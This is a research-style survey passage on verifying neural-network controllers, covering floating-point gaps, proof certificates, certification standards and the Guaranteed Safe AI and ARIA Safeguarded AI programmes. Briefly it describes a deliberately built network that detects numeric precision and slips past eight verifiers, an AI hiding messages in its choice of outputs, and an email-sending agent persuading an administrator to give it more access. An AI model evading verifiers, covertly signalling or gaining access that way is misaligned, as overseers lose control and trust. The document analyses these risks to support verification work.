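Rounding causes disputes even between correct tools. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by up to a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool is not penalized, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

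### The network that runs is not quite the network in the proof

Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round every result. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of additions, which can vary with the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

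Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how far the two functions can differ. They added neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits that compute sums like this one and whose result switches the network's behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten. They tested eight verifiers, one in three configurations, and all of them missed the network that detects precision.

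An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, and rounding normally changes an output very little. For an ordinary network, rounding matters when the proof has almost no margin. The docking certificate in the section on certificates has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ at each step, and single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Rounding would be far too small to invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.15, like the four-piece proof for the one-number system.

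Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier for deployed networks would have to model the exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations. That is more realistic for a small controller on a dedicated chip than for a large network on a shared graphics processor. Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

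### Proofs that a small program can check

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible because mature verifiers are large and complex. Researchers have proved individual parts correct, including the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that splits the input space (Davis, Sha and colleagues, *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, 2026).

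Most effort goes into verifiers that output a proof, which a much smaller program can check. For ReLU networks, the basic unit of proof is a list of multipliers called a *Farkas certificate*. In the one-number system with u = −0.5x, a violation at positive x would have to satisfy both

x ≤ 1 and −0.6x ≤ −1

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.6 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.4, which is false, so no such x exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 0.6 and 1. Finding them may take a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes one multiplication and one addition, and a checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows linearly with the size of the inequalities and multipliers.

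A full proof needs a certificate for every branch of the search, so proofs become extremely large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers must switch off some of their optimisations while producing proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing unused steps. The method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

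The checker also has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. It therefore shares some of the verifier's weaknesses. Researchers have since written a precise checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the checker correct. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a single definition of the network in the proof assistant Lean, both to run the network and to check certificates about it, which narrows the gap between the verified network and the deployed one.

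The technique is sound and available, but few results rely on it. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, and the closed-loop and certificate results in earlier sections depend mainly on trust in the tools.

### What certification asks for

Regulators require catastrophic failures of large passenger aircraft to be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish this rate, because by the formula for failure-free samples, 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for 342 years.

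The probabilistic guarantees in earlier sections are nowhere near this target:

| Result | Failures that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| Prashant and Easwaran, CartPole | Up to 15% of runs |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, interval shields | 1% to 50% of runs, depending on the task |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian process shield | 1 in 10,000 steps, or 18 an hour at 50 steps per second |
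| Aviation target | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Proofs without probabilities, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks, rule out failure if their premises hold, so the risk depends on how often a premise fails. If an aircraft meets one obstacle an hour and its detector misses one in a million, misses alone occur at 1,000 times the target rate.

No component has to meet the target alone. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This is a good reason to pair a learned controller with a verified fallback, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, both fail when it misses an obstacle.

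Aviation rules do not assign failure rates to software. They prescribe how rigorously engineers must specify, review and test it, according to how severe a failure would be. Those methods link each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a single weight in a network. Regulators are therefore writing new guidance, and reinforcement learning comes late in the queue:

- EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. An extension to reinforcement learning is to follow.
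- Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.
- The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft had a target publication date of June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE, one of the two standards bodies behind it, lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

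Road vehicles have three relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI directly. All three call for a structured argument from the manufacturer, backed by evidence. A formal proof can support one step of that argument, provided the manufacturer also justifies the proof's premises.

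### Monitored, tested or argued

The premises differ in how an engineer can defend them:

| Premise | While the machine runs | Before deployment | What remains a matter of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every hazard | No direct check | Review, and simulation of verified controllers | That nobody has overlooked a hazard |
| Perception is accurate to within ε | Compare the camera with radar, and each frame with the last | Measure errors against an independent sensor | That test scenes resemble those in service |
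| The dynamics match the model | Compare each transition with the prediction | Fresh, independent samples | That the fallback can still act once a mismatch appears |
| The model includes every delay and hidden variable | Time stamps reveal delays | Measure response times | That no other variable matters |
| The verifier's verdict is correct | No check needed | An independent proof checker | That the small checker is correct |
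| The deployed network is the verified one | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights | Run both versions on the same inputs | That rounding stays within the proof's margin |

Run-time monitors like those in the last section are best at catching errors in the dynamics model, because every transition tests it. They are worse at catching perception errors, because comparing two sensors reveals an error only when they disagree, and both can miss the same pedestrian in fog.

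## Plans to extend verified control to powerful AI systems

The networks in earlier sections each steer one machine, and an engineer can list the variables that describe it. Some AI safety researchers want to put the same kind of check around much more capable AI, which might run power grids, design drugs or carry out research. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should affect the world only through an arrangement with three parts:

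- A *world model* predicts what each output would do, with its uncertainty stated.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the output meets the specification under the model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

Verified control is a small-scale instance of the plan by Dalrymple and colleagues, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. In the shielded one-number system, the equation next x = 1.1x + u + w is the world model, the limits −1 and 1 are the specification, and the check on the next state is the verifier. Their plan allows the AI itself to remain a black box, like the network behind a shield.

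*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator, such as DreamerV3's model, is at level 1 of 5 for world models. Hand-written specifications of limited properties, such as the speed limit for the docking spacecraft, are at level 3 of 7. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9 of 10 for verifiers. By this measure, verified control has made much more progress on verification than on specification.

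Dalrymple and colleagues also note that a small chance of model error at each step adds up over a long run, as discussed in the section on data. If an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, a one-in-a-million chance of error per action gives a guarantee of only 69% over a year. They suggest approving the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

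### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules from which to deduce guarantees, and that even with such rules, accurate data about a real situation would be hard to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather study specific threats directly.

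His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. He says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, like a reachable set that is larger than the true one. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, one would reject every sequence encoding a protein that might get the virus into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on the same article, Omohundro suggests the simpler rule that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

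Omohundro's list is feasible because the verifier only has to compare sequences, not prove anything about biology. Safety then depends on the experts who compile the list. Ammann's test still needs a trustworthy model of how proteins bind. It also covers only viral infection, whereas the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for this task includes toxic chemicals.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest defining a set of behaviours each person might show and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This can work when physics limits the set. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop. A pedestrian who runs at up to 3 metres per second can cover 6 metres in that time, so the car has to slow down whenever someone is within about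 6 metres of its path. That rule is usable on a motorway but would make traffic very slow on a busy street. Physics sets no comparable limit on what people might do after reading a message, so a set certain to contain every response would be too large to prove much about.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier needs a bound that holds for everything the specification covers. The AI's predictions may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least exposes those assumptions to criticism.

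### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are routine to write for controllers but difficult for chatbots. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimises against it.

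Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, gives a formula as an example. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that

someone is harmed when the AI acts, and would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing.

The second condition excludes accidents that the AI did not cause, but it fails for machines that need constant control. Suppose harm in the one-number system means x leaving its range. From x = 0.5, doing nothing takes x out of range on the eighth step. Over any horizon of at least eight steps, a controller that pushed x out of range immediately would satisfy the formula, because x would have left its range anyway. A power grid also needs constant balancing, so it has the same problem. Comparing the AI with the existing controller instead of with inaction would fix this fault, but someone would have to notice it first.

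Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture human values. It can list the states to avoid, or require only that a backup controller can still recover, as in the black-box Simplex architecture. She accepts that natural language is too open-ended for this approach, which she does not consider promising for chatbots. One commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

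Ammann does answer a narrower worry, that an AI could hide messages in its outputs. If the verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,000 delivery schedules are acceptable, the choice among them can convey about 10 bits. A rule such as "choose the cheapest" could make the answer unique, but the proof would have to rule out every cheaper schedule, which is usually much harder than showing that one schedule is safe. She would therefore also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

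### Do the proofs reach the dangerous systems?

Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. The closed-loop proofs described earlier involved controllers with at most a thousand neurons. Ammann agrees, but replies that the guarantee concerns what the AI's outputs would do under the world model, not its weights. This is a good reply, since shields work the same way.

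His comment on her article is harder to answer. He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite current or near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. He called the idea "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way.

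Ammann's own list of suitable uses supports his complaint about scope. It includes electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, all far from a general-purpose assistant. She argues that many narrow applications can add up, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage from hostile people or AI systems. Omohundro goes further, arguing that powerful AI is likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, so a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe.

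Protecting infrastructure is a good reason to do the work, but it is a different goal from controlling powerful AI. A verified grid controller does not restrict an AI agent that somebody runs elsewhere without a verifier. To restrict such agents, developers would have to agree to use verifiers, and the British programme originally hoped to bring about that agreement.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

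The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a "gatekeeper" built with the help of AI:

1. AI models help experts write a world model and a specification, and people audit every change.
2. A training loop adapts a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the network meets the specification.
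4. A small, verified program checks the proof, and only a network that passes goes into service.

The thesis lists counterexample-guided training, shields and the black-box Simplex architecture for the training loop. Its possible certificates include barrier functions, reach-avoid supermartingales and contraction metrics. The programme therefore planned to scale up the methods of verified control.

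It also had a political aim. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple found that rival powers could have reason to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. For this to hold, the arrangement would have to make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years and, until then, provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value.

In November 2025, ARIA called off its selection of a team for the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities without a dedicated team. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

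Ammann later took over as director. The new thesis, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), differs from the first in most of its main choices:

| | 2024 thesis | Version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Show that powerful AI can work usefully behind a gatekeeper | Build tools with which AI agents can model and verify systems on a large scale |
| £18 million for machine learning | A dedicated team | Moved to the tools |
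| International agreement on gatekeepers | The most ambitious goal | Less likely to come in time, so the focus is on resilience |
| Applications | Physical operations such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, physical systems as the tools mature |

The cancelled part included the experiment most relevant to verified control. ARIA had wanted to show in simulation that a learned controller for a complex system could have proven probabilistic safety bounds and outperform uncertified controllers. The programme no longer has a team dedicated to testing this, though the cancellation is not evidence that the experiment would have failed.

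ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA says that progress has disproved this assumption.

The first phase of applications had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA does not report a verified controller from this work, but under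 the 2024 thesis, first-phase teams only had to gather requirements and draft models and specifications by hand.

Some theoretical work relevant to control continues. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a University of Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates as active. Version 2.0 also keeps the aim of certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one system. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and its newest funding, £22 million for eight projects, is for cybersecurity. The emphasis has shifted since the 2024 thesis, which suggested verifying an AI that balances an electricity grid. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of systems such as grids.

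### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI has now removed much of that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

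*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a small proof checker catches any invalid step in such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

AI could greatly reduce the work involved in verified control. It could write theorem-prover proofs like the one for the stop-sign car, propose barrier functions, or prove that a neural-network verifier has no bugs, a task researchers have considered close to infeasible. But AI cannot find a proof where none exists; in the one-number system, for example, no controller can be proved safe once the model error ε exceeds 1. Only better data or a better model can change that.

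The proofs about the 123 libraries also avoid the two hardest problems of verifying a physical system, which are modeling the world and specifying what the system must do. The proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The world model is the chip's instruction set, which people designed and wrote down exactly. The same basic requirement, no memory errors, applies to every program. The code that runs the stop-sign car could meet this requirement while the car drove past the sign, because a memory-safety proof does not cover brakes or wet roads.

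Such proofs are still valuable in machines. Version 2.0 of the thesis cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the software's behaviour but not the helicopter's flight.

AI can also help write models and specifications, but a proof checker does not catch errors in them. If an AI assistant left the hidden term 0.3x³ out of its model of the one-number system, the checker would accept a proof that u = −0.2x is safe, although the real system would move from x = 1 to 1.2.

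For this reason, Ammann does not want to automate world modelling completely, and wants people to be able to audit the models. Version 2.0 notes that as proof becomes automatic, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. Someone still has to read and understand the model, even if nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof. The thesis also lists as an open question how far the programme can rely on AI systems to remain steerable.

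### Physical plant and general agents

The limits are very different for a physical plant, such as a grid or a chemical works, and for a general agent that acts through language and software:

| | Electricity grid | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Voltages, power flows, equipment settings | Files and accounts, but also what people know and intend |
| Actions | Switching and changing output, within known limits | Any text, program or purchase its access allows |
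| Rules of change | Circuit equations and measured demand | Partly software, partly human decisions |
| Hazards | Overloads and blackouts, with numerical limits | Fraud, manipulation, dangerous advice |
| Fallback | The existing controller | Stopping the agent, which does not undo what it has sent |

The 2024 thesis selected applications that fit the first column, where the science is well understood, the outcome does not depend too sensitively on starting conditions, and an existing controller provides a baseline.

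Even a power grid depends on human behaviour, but mostly on people's combined demand. Ammann notes that models can account for it when the law of large numbers smooths out individual choices. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. If an AI sends them all the same price signal, their choices are no longer independent and the 1-megawatt estimate no longer holds. The model must therefore include the AI's influence on the people it serves.

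Some of a general agent's behavior can also be verified. The computer it runs on is a designed system with a known state, so a proof could show that the agent's programs cannot open a network connection or read a protected file. One aim of ARIA's new cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents. A proof can cover every route through the software, but not what people do with the agent's permitted output. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade an administrator to grant it more access without the software violating its specification.
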